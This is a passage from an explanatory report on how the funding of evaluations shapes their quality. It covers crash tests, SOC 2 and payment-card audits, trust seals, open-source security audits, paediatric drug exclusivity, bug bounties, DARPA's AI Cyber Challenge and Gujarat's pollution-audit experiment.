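Each insurer could still have left the others to pay, since the ratings are public and help insurers that contribute nothing. Insurers probably contribute partly because the sums are so small. American drivers pay well over $200 billion a year for motor insurance, and $20 million is less than 0.01% of that. IIHS also provides some things only to its members, including test reports that help them judge whether the damage or injuries in a claim are plausible.

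Some tests still reflect the interests of those who pay for them. From 1992 to 2010, IIHS tested how much damage cars suffered in low-speed bumps, which matters a great deal to insurers because they pay for repairs, but has very little to do with whether people survive crashes. Insurers also bear only part of the cost of a death, because many policies pay far less than the value the government puts on a life. They gained enough from safer cars to pay for a $20 million programme, but they might not have paid for one costing a hundred times as much.

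Insurers would have less reason to pay for tests of a product that rarely causes harm but could cause a catastrophe, because they might collect premiums for decades without enough claims to learn whether good test results meant lower risk. This is a problem for proposals to make AI developers buy insurance.

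## Cybersecurity audits paid for by the audited company

A company that stores other people's data, such as a cloud provider or a payroll firm, usually chooses and pays whoever checks its security. Two common checks are the SOC 2 report, which business customers ask for, and the payment-card assessment, which banks require from shops. Researchers have directly tested the quality of such checks and found that many are superficial. For shared open-source software, the problem is instead that often nobody asks for an audit.

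### What a SOC 2 report covers

Suppose a hospital wants an outside company to run its payroll. It cannot easily inspect that company's computers, so it asks for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The payroll company hires an accounting firm to produce one. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the standards for this work, and state law allows only licensed accountants to do it, as AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*.

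The payroll company describes its system and lists its controls, which are the measures it takes to protect data. It might promise to close the account of anyone who leaves within a day. The accountants check whether the controls are well designed and, in the fuller "Type 2" version, whether they worked over several months. For example, they might check when the accounts of a sample of former employees were closed. The audited company decides which of five subjects the report covers: security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. It therefore has some control over what is evaluated as well as who evaluates it.

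The hospital receives a report with the system description and the accountants' tests, results and opinion. Only specified parties with enough knowledge of the system may see it, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, so outsiders cannot easily compare one firm's reports with another's. The report has no pass mark, although some vendors advertise "SOC certification".

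Audits cost from a few thousand dollars to many tens of thousands, depending on the company's size and the scope of the work. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous account by a customer of the compliance company Delve, describes a SOC 2 offer that started at $15,000, fell to $13,000 during the sales call, and dropped to $6,000 once the customer threatened to go to a competitor. For that price, Delve also offered a 200-hour test of the customer's defences and help with a second security standard.

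### How shops prove that they protect card data

Visa, Mastercard and the other card brands set up a council that writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A shop that handles card data has to show its bank that it complies, or it may lose the account it uses to take card payments. The shop chooses and pays an assessor, normally from the council's approved list. The bank sees the assessor's reports, but the shop's customers generally do not.

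Card-industry security requirements grow with the size of the shop, according to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020). All shops fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pass a quarterly scan, in which a scanning company's software looks for flaws from outside. Those with more than six million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit, and those with between one and six million may need one. Most online shops are much smaller, so no auditor visits them.

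Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could automatically verify a shop's answers to only 31 of the 340 questions on the longest self-assessment questionnaire. They found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully, though a card brand may fine a shop if a breach later reveals that it did not comply.

### Why customers pay for the certificate and not the work

Business customers create strong demand for audit reports. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that large buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits to judge suppliers. In June 2026, the compliance vendor Scytale drove an illuminated truck around New York Tech Week to warn start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they did not have (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*).

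A customer whose purchasing rules only require a report will accept one from a quick audit. Suppose a start-up needs a SOC 2 report to win a contract that would bring in $100,000 of profit (all figures are invented). A quick audit costs $6,000 and a thorough one $40,000. The thorough audit would lower the chance of a serious breach by one percentage point. A breach would cost the start-up $1 million and everyone else $9 million, so the thorough audit prevents $100,000 of expected harm, only $10,000 of it to the start-up. It makes no sense for the start-up to pay another $34,000 to save $10,000, and a thorough auditor might also find something that delays the contract.

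If the customer read the report closely and refused a superficial one, the start-up would pay $40,000 to win the contract. Some customers do refuse superficial reports. Jeff Cook, an accountant who performs these audits, told the Journal of Accountancy that a rejected report is "not worth the paper it's on". However, reading a long technical report takes expertise, and a customer that does the work improves security for the start-up's other customers without being paid for it.

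### A shop with 35 flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested the card industry's scanners by building an online shop with 35 known security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the industry's rules required the shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers then ordered scans as ordinary customers would, fixed only what each scanner required, and ordered another scan to get the certificate.

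Six scanning services certified the shop. The researchers did not name them, partly because some vendors' terms forbid customers from publishing test results, so the letters identifying the services here are arbitrary.

| Scanner | On the approved list | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Fixes required to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 21 |
| B | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 10 |
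| C | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 10 |
| D | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 13 |
| E | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 9 |
| F | No | $67 a month | 7 | 3 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Even scanner A left seven that the rules required the shop to fix. None detected that the shop accepted customers' passwords over an unencrypted connection. All six detected that its database was reachable from the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only A and D required a fix. Some flaws are hard to detect from outside, and specialised website scanners also missed most of them, but that does not excuse issuing a certificate after finding a serious flaw.

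Price was also a poor guide to quality. Scanner C used B's technology and produced the same results for a sixth of the price. D cost half as much as C but required more fixes. A shop would have had trouble choosing a thorough scan but could buy an easy pass for very little.

The researchers then checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments, using 17 tests that would not disrupt them. In May 2019, 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and 43 per cent had two or more. The most common flaw, on 63 per cent of sites, was loading code from other websites without checking it for tampering. Only scanner A had flagged this in the test shop. More seriously, 14 per cent of the sites did not redirect visitors from an unencrypted connection to an encrypted one.

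The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, since banks require it, but could not confirm this for each site. Some banks may not have checked. The results for the test shop don't depend on this assumption, so they are stronger evidence against the scanners, although they cover only six of the 97 vendors approved at the time.

### When a seal of approval is a bad sign

A lax certificate can be worse than useless if it mainly attracts companies that need to look trustworthy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this with TRUSTe, whose privacy seal appeared on many well-known websites. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what they reported about their own practices.

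Edelman examined how the sites actually behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs sites offered and looked for spyware. Edelman, who served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this, compared about half a million of the most popular sites.

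Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for popularity and compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the test.

TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and did not stop sites from sending large amounts of email, so some sites probably failed Edelman's test without breaking the rules. TRUSTe (2006) replied to the study that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. This is compatible with Edelman's findings, because certification may have improved each site a little while still attracting worse sites than average. But sites had little to fear once they had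 the seal. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

BBBOnLine, a competitor of TRUSTe, checked applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to show that its seal indicated a trustworthy site, and the apparent advantage disappeared among sites with forms or downloads. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals, while TRUSTe had more than 1,500 certified sites in 2006. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones. Stricter checks may have been better for visitors, but the sites paid for the seals, and few of them chose the stricter one.

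### The accusations against Delve

Software vendors now sell tools that collect the evidence for a SOC 2 audit, and many also introduce the customer to an accounting firm. This can save a lot of tedious work. But an accounting firm that gets most of its business from one vendor has reason to keep that vendor happy, and the vendor has usually promised its customers a fast, clean report. KPMG, a large accounting firm, warns customers to check whether such a relationship compromises the auditor's independence.

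Delve, founded in 2023, raised $32 million in July 2025 on the promise that its AI could make companies compliant in days. In March 2026 DeepDelver accused it of giving customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and of writing the auditors' conclusions for them. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that some conclusions allegedly existed before the audited period ended.

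Delve denies the accusations, saying that independent auditors issue the reports and that the evidence critics called fake consisted of standard templates. Chio (2026) argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations show how far a report can differ from a supplier's actual practice.

DeepDelver found identical standard text in 99.8 per cent of 494 leaked reports, according to Development Corporate. This alone does not prove fraud, because auditors reuse wording for good reasons. Identical risk assessments and test results for very different companies would be much harder to explain. A customer who received only one of the reports could not have noticed the repetition.

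Auditors had begun to worry before the accusations became public. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy quoted some who complained of template reports and pressure on fees. In May the AICPA told its peer reviewers, accountants who check the work of other accounting firms, that looking at a single SOC 2 audit was often not enough. According to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* in the Journal of Accountancy, reviewers may now compare about five of a firm's reports for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests if its timetables look unreasonable. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers before they examined firms that do SOC 2 work. A firm that fails its review may have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review its audits.

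Comparing several reports is a sensible way to detect templated ones, but an accounting firm normally chooses and pays its own peer reviewer, and reviews happen only once every three years. The AICPA is also considering a quality badge for SOC auditors. The badge could have the same problem as the reports unless someone other than the auditors pays for it and tests them.

### What the audits still achieve

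Even a superficial audit can make a company do things it would otherwise neglect. The test shop had to fix 13 flaws to get a certificate from the $250 scanner, and 3 to get one from the worst scanner. A small shop without a security specialist might never have found any of them. Preparing for SOC 2 makes a young company write down who can see customers' data, which is useful even if the accountant barely looks at the record. Pawlicki argues that most companies hire credible firms and that most accountants use the new tools properly.

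Assessors can also lose their accreditation. The card industry's council told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warns scanning companies or removes them from its list, and that it keeps changing its tests so that the companies cannot learn them. Because one council controls the list, the researchers thought better enforcement was a realistic goal. However, the council said it acts on feedback from the scanning companies' customers, and a shop that got an easy pass has no reason to complain.

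The council could instead order scans of flawed shops without telling the scanners they are being tested, as Rahaman and colleagues did. The researchers spent only $1,198 on scans, helped by two free trials. IIHS buys its cars from ordinary dealers for the same reason, and an experiment with pollution auditors combined surprise re-checks with a change in who paid. Shops would still pay for their own scans, but scanners would put their business at risk by being lenient.

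None of this shows how many breaches the audits prevent. In 2013 criminals stole the details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target, which had been certified as compliant, but a single case is little evidence of how well audits work on average. A useful study would compare breaches at similar companies that had thorough audits, superficial audits or none. Companies would have to disclose which kind they had bought, and those with superficial audits would be least willing to take part.

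### Open-source software and the Heartbleed flaw

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change, usually without paying. Companies build their products on thousands of open-source components, many of them maintained by volunteers. A hospital can demand an audit report from its payroll supplier, but neither has a contract with the volunteers whose code the supplier uses.

In April 2014 researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. The flaw could expose passwords and other secrets held in a server's memory, and it had been in released versions for two years. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's finances, wrote that the project typically received about $2,000 a year in donations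 and had one person working on it full time. It earned more from consulting, but customers paid for features they wanted rather than for reviews of old code.

Within weeks, about a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, pledged $3.9 million over three years to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a new fund run by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit industry body. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported an independent audit of the code. Each company gave about $100,000 a year, a trivial sum for any of them. All of them had depended on OpenSSL before the flaw was made public and could have paid for the same work years earlier, but each could also wait for another to do it. A public disaster led them to stop waiting, at least for a while. In 2020 the initiative's work moved to a successor, the Open Source Security Foundation.

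The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, an American non-profit founded in 2015, raises money from sponsors to pay for software audits. It hires security firms, agrees the scope with the software's maintainers and publishes the reports once the maintainers have had time to fix the flaws. The sponsor therefore doesn't choose a friendly auditor or suppress the results, and the maintainers pay nothing.

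Audits organized by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund have found serious problems in widely used software. In 2016 the French firm Quarkslab found eight critical flaws in VeraCrypt, a program for encrypting files. In 2021 Google agreed to pay for audits of eight projects, including Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code. The Git report, published in January 2023, listed 35 findings, two of them critical. Git's code had been public for 17 years by then, but making code public does not mean anyone is paid to spend weeks looking for mistakes in it.

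Finding flaws creates work for maintainers, who may have no time to fix them. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which the federal government set up in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, therefore pays mainly for maintenance. By late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects. It has also paid for audits through the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, and for bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. German taxpayers fund this work, which benefits programmers around the world.

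An audit also covers only the code that existed when the auditors read it. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that a routine task was running about half a second slower than it should. The cause was a back door in XZ Utils, a small open-source component. The person who inserted it had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's overworked volunteer maintainer. An audit a year earlier would not have found the back door, because it was not there yet, but paying for a second maintainer might have made the project harder to take over.

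## Prizes and rewards for producing evidence

A prize pays only for evidence that is delivered, whereas a security auditor is paid whether or not the audit finds anything useful. The funder specifies the evidence it wants, doesn't need to know in advance who can produce it, and pays nothing for failed attempts. The producer bears the risk of failure and will want compensation for it. If a study costs $10 million and has an even chance of success (invented figures), it is worth attempting only if the prize is more than $20 million.

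### Six more months without competition

Doctors often give children drugs that companies have tested only in adults. Historically, only about a quarter of approved drugs in the United States had enough data from children to support instructions for treating them, according to *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007). In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more of this data, with little effect. In 1997 Congress offered them a reward. A company that completes the studies the FDA asks for gets six more months before cheap copies can compete with its drug.

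The FDA asks for the studies in a document called a written request. According to FDA's *Pediatric Drug Development* (2023), the request generally covers the type of study, what to measure, which safety concerns to watch, how to analyse the results and when to finish. A company can propose studies, but the FDA decides what to request, and the company may decline. The company gets no reward for studies that do not fairly respond to the request.

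The reward does not depend on a favourable result. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, examined four cancer drugs that earned the extra six months of exclusivity, only one of which won approval for use in children. If only favourable results earned the reward, companies would have reason to choose easy tests and abandon worrying ones. The results must also go on the drug's label, so a company cannot collect the reward and hide the findings.

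The extra six months cover sales to adults as well as children, as RAPS notes, so the reward is much larger than the children's market could support. Patients and insurers pay for it because they wait another six months for cheaper copies, so Congress does not have to budget for it.

### What companies spent and earned

Li and colleagues estimated the costs and returns for nine drugs whose makers submitted studies from 2002 to 2004. The median cost per written request was $12.3 million, and costs ranged from $5.1 million to $43.8 million. The median net return was $134 million, and returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $508 million. The return had little to do with the findings, as five of the nine drugs illustrate. The costs in the table are after tax and adjusted for timing.

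| Condition studied | Cost | Net return | Result for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $6.9 million | $507.9 million | Approved for ages 1 to 17 |
| Depression and anxiety | $34.7 million | $242.4 million | No benefit shown; warning about suicidal behaviour |
| Type 2 diabetes | $6.2 million | $134.3 million | Too little data to recommend use |
| High blood pressure | $10.4 million | $40.9 million | New dosing information |
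| Bacterial infection | $13.2 million | –$8.9 million | Approved for infants, but not recommended for meningitis |

To value the six months, Li and colleagues took 10 per cent off a drug's annual sales *S* for discounts. They assumed that half of the rest remained after production and marketing costs, and that tax took 30 per cent of that. The reward is then worth

½ × *S* × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.16 × *S*

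before an adjustment for how long the company must wait for it. A drug with sales of $1 billion a year earns about $158 million and one with sales of $50 million earns about $8 million. How many children are ill, and how much doctors learn from the study, make no difference.

The median of $134 million overstates the usual return, because five of the nine drugs sold more than $1 billion a year, while only 22 per cent of the 59 drugs in the programme during those years did. Median sales among the 59 were $181 million. By the same formula, the reward for a drug with those sales is worth about $29 million, compared with a typical after-tax cost of about $10 million. The estimates also leave out some costs, such as developing a version that children can swallow, and any sales lost because a study found harm.

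Sarpatwari and colleagues found a similar spread among the four cancer drugs they studied. The trials cost companies an average of $39 million per drug, and the extra exclusivity brought in between $42 million and $741 million in revenue. These revenues are before production costs and tax, so they are not comparable with Li and colleagues' net returns. Ruxolitinib, which earned the $741 million, did not gain approval for children.

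The public got useful information for its money. Of the 59 drugs, 20 had gained new dosing instructions, new safety information or a finding that the drug did not work in children. Congress could have paid the makers of best-selling drugs less for this information. But cutting the reward to three months would have increased the loss on the antibiotic in the table and still left the reflux drug's maker with a net gain of $250 million. Paying each company its costs plus a fixed margin would match rewards to costs better, though the government would need a budget for it.

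The reward also gives companies little reason to hurry, because the extra months begin only when the existing protection ends. The four cancer drugs qualified for it between 11 and 13 years after they first went on sale.

### Ordering the studies instead

Since 2003 a parallel law, the Pediatric Research Equity Act, has required companies to study certain new drugs in children at their own expense and without a reward. FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) counts 1,313 label changes from 1998 to 2024 that resulted from the children's programmes. The 2003 law alone accounts for 64 per cent, the reward alone for 20 per cent and the two together for 10 per cent. The mandate covers only the uses for which a company seeks approval, and it exempts most drugs for rare diseases. The FDA can use a written request to ask about other uses and about the exempt drugs.

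Companies finish many of the mandated studies late, and unfavorable results take longer to reach doctors than favorable ones. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* found that a new approval for children took an average of 5.7 years to appear on the label, while a finding that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took 8.3 years. Only seven drugs had such a finding, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but companies have more reason to hurry when a study may bring in new customers.

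Until this year the FDA could not fine a company for failing to do these studies. A law of 3 February 2026 changed the consequences, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Dark Side of PREA* (2026). JD Supra's *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act* explains that the FDA may now treat a drug as illegally labelled if its maker is not pursuing the studies with due diligence. The campaign group Kids v Cancer's *One Pager of the Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* says an earlier bill aimed to give the FDA the same powers it has over other required studies. The FDA has seldom enforced those other requirements, so the change may achieve little by itself.

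Companies have sometimes collected the reward for studies that the mandate already required. In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA proposed to stop this by issuing written requests only when it wanted more than the mandate required, reasoning that companies complete mandated studies without the reward. Some commenters replied that the change could reduce the number of studies (Craven, 2023, *Commenters push back on FDA’s plans for PREA compliance, pediatric exclusivity*). They may be right, given how many mandated studies are late, but rewarding companies for studies they already have to do is an expensive way to speed them up. The guidance was still a draft in September 2025.

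A drug that has lost its patent and other protection has no exclusivity to extend, so the National Institutes of Health pays for trials of such drugs. Congress has authorised $25 million a year for this since 2002 but has not appropriated it, so the agency has to find the money elsewhere. By September 2025 the programme had contributed to 26 label changes, including one on lithium for children with bipolar disorder. The programme saves money by studying children who are already taking a drug and collecting a few drops of blood during their routine tests. It capped its main contracts at $11 million in total for 2025, less than the median cost of studying a single drug in Li and colleagues' sample.

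### Paying for each flaw

A company that offers a bug bounty usually sets the price for each flaw, decides which of its systems outsiders may test and judges their reports. It may also restrict when the finder can publish. Payments range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands, according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), an announcement from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

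Bounty hunters earn more by finding more flaws, whereas the payment-card scanners in the flawed-shop experiment were paid by customers who wanted to pass. But hunters also weigh the reward against the time a flaw takes to find. Suppose one flaw takes 10 hours to find and pays $1,000, while a more dangerous one takes 300 hours and pays $10,000. The first pays $100 an hour and the second about $33, so a sensible hunter does not look for the more dangerous one. The company could raise the reward, but it does not know how well hidden its flaws are.

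### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build AI systems that would find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. It offered $29.5 million in prizes and required finalists to release their systems to the public (DARPA, 2024). Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025, and the top three won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

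The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software for the final. Together, the seven systems found 54 (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, which had different rules, systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 per cent. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for them. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so these results are probably a poor guide to what the best ones can do now.

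DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, such as finding or repairing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows total spending of $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final. That total excludes the prizes and the two years the teams spent building their systems. The prize money comes to about $1.6 million for each of the 18 real flaws, but DARPA mainly wanted the tools, which others can now run for little more than the cost of computing.

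A high score did not always mean a better method. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the contest in *SoK* and found that several systems broke down during the final. They concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

The scoring also penalised teams that submitted many wrong answers. Theori, a security company, would have come second without the penalties but finished third, which cost it $1.5 million. Without such a rule, a team could submit thousands of guesses and leave the software's maintainers to sort through them.

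### When a prize is likely to work

The funder must be able to specify the evidence it wants and check whether it has received it. This is fairly easy for a software flaw, because a judge can run the program and see it fail. Nobody could write equally clear rules for a prize that rewards showing a drug is safe in children. The FDA avoids the problem by specifying a study and rewarding its completion. Even when the goals are clear, the rules may need testing. In the Cyber Challenge semifinal, a team could earn points for repairing a flaw only if it had also proved that the flaw existed, which disadvantaged teams that were better at repair. The organisers changed the rule for the final and held three unscored practice rounds.

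Competitors also need enough money to last until the prize is paid. A drug company can usually find $12 million for a set of trials, but a university team often cannot. DARPA's finalists each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model credits to use in the final. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits. Competitors also risk losing money in crowded contests. If ten equally good teams each had to spend $1 million to compete for a single $5 million prize, their average winnings would be $500,000, so most of them would be better off not entering.

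Entrants in the Cyber Challenge could easily access the software because it was open source. When outsiders cannot examine a product without its maker's permission, a prize for finding problems depends on the cooperation of the company whose sales the findings may hurt.

Finally, the reward should not favour reassuring findings. Paediatric exclusivity comes close to this, but a finding of harm can still reduce sales. Let *R* be the reward, *C* the cost of the study, *q* the chance of a bad result and *L* the profit the company would lose from one. Ignoring any new sales from a good result, the company gains from the study if

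*R* > *C* + *q* × *L*

For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, the reward, *R*, is about $158 million. If the study costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of a bad result, the company should go ahead unless that result would cost it more than $740 million. For a drug with sales of $50 million a year, the reward is only about $8 million, so the company should refuse even if it is certain of a good result.

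### Why a lack of reports does not prove safety

A bounty gives people a reason to look for problems and report them, but it pays nothing for a careful search that finds none. A lack of reports may mean that the product is safe or that the people who would have searched found better-paid work elsewhere.

When a bounty turns up no serious flaw, how reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was, which the company running the bounty seldom knows. Suppose there is an even chance that a product has a serious flaw. If bounty hunters would find such a flaw 30 per cent of the time and they report nothing, the chance that it is there falls to 0.35 / 0.85, or 41 per cent. If they would find it 86 per cent of the time, the share of planted flaws that the Cyber Challenge finalists found between them, the chance falls to 0.07 / 0.57, or 12 per cent.

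Planting flaws makes it possible to estimate how thorough a search was, as in the Cyber Challenge and the test of payment-card scanners. The estimate will be too optimistic if the real flaws are harder to find than the planted ones. A funder that wants to know whether a product is safe should therefore pay for a full search even if it finds nothing, and plant a few difficult flaws to check how carefully the searchers looked.

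## Pollution audits and other attempts to separate payer from evaluator

An evaluator's care can be checked by planting flaws or by sending someone else to repeat the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used repeat measurements to check pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment that also changed who chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, they found that after these changes auditors filed far fewer false reports and the dirtiest factories polluted less.

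### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court decided that government inspections were failing and ordered yearly audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

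The scheme had safeguards. An audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and had to renew its certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report and close a plant that submitted no report at all.

Judging by the prices plants paid for audits, these rules seem to have achieved little. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. The board only skimmed the reports because it did not believe them. Manufacturers asked the High Court to abolish the audits, complaining that nobody used them.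 According to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the court refused in 2010 and told the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

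- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to re-measure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

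Research funders supplied the money in the pool, so the plants under the new system got their audits free. The experiment therefore did not test whether the plants would have accepted a levy to pay for the audits.

The researchers scored each auditor by subtracting the re-measured reading from the auditor's reading and dividing by the standard deviation of the re-measured readings for that pollutant. They averaged the results for water and for air separately, then took the mean of the two. An auditor who scored −0.3 had reported pollution 0.3 standard deviations too low on average. They used averages because pollution varies from day to day, so even an honest auditor's readings will sometimes differ from the second set. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000. A team that did 15 of these audits would lose 262,500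 rupees a year, or about $5,250, by falling from the top group to the bottom.

### Fewer false reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, who had no warning that this might happen. The table covers eight air and water pollutants.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
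|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit when re-measured | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent. Auditors usually falsified readings by reporting a figure just under the limit, which looked less suspicious than a very clean result. For particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors hired by the plants put 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In fact, only 19 per cent were in that range, and 59 per cent were over the limit. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors putting 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit when the true share was 14 per cent.

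In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit report, with or without the new system. The dirtiest plants may have been among them. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between plants that did and did not submit reports, the fall in false reports was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

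### Less pollution from the worst plants

Survey teams measured pollution in both groups about six months after the last audits. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports a 28 per cent reduction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed.

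The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The board's penalties probably explain why the rise was so small. When its own inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even when audits were honest.

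Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They call these estimates far from definitive, partly because the cost includes the pollution equipment that plants bought but not the expense of running it.

### Which of the changes mattered

All the plants under the new system got all four changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have required splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small would not have given a clear answer.

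The evidence on some parts of the new system is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations under the new system but not in the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Surprise re-measurement may also have worked on its own. After the colleges re-measured one of an auditor's ordinary client plants, the auditor seems to have become more accurate at plants that still chose and paid it, though Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative. If it holds, a regulator could improve auditee-pays audits, including the security audits companies buy, without changing who pays.

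A higher fee alone would probably have done little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money and still make up numbers.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the central pool, so its results do not prove that pooled payment works. If the regulator picks the auditor at random and fixes the fee, the auditor has much less reason to please the plant, even if the plant pays the bill. A pool would achieve little if plants could still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors would get more work.

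Two years is also too short to show whether the people doing the re-measuring would eventually start colluding with the auditors. Auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day.

### What happened to the reform

Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* lists random assignment and double-checking among the new requirements but does not mention a bonus for accuracy. Software now picks the auditor without input from officials, and the plants pay a fixed cost. 3ie, which helped fund the study, confirms in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that auditors get a predetermined fee. The board was still allotting auditors at random in 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders*.

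The audits remained far from perfect. In 2022, *Other important issues*, by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, examined reports on 26 units, including power stations and refineries. Only six gave total air pollution emissions, and five of those had calculated them incorrectly. Some data did not match the board's own inspections, and the public could not see any of the reports. The review shows that an independent auditor can still do poor work if the regulator does not follow up, though it did not test random assignment, since nobody re-measured the pollution. In 2021, 105 of the board's 513 approved posts were vacant.

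Another state, Odisha, came closer to a true pooled fund. Under a decision by the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), medium-risk plants pay the board an annual audit fee, which is 25,000 rupees for larger plants. The board picks an auditor at random and pays the auditor directly. Plants that submit an audit are exempt from routine inspections, so the board has fewer chances to notice a false report.

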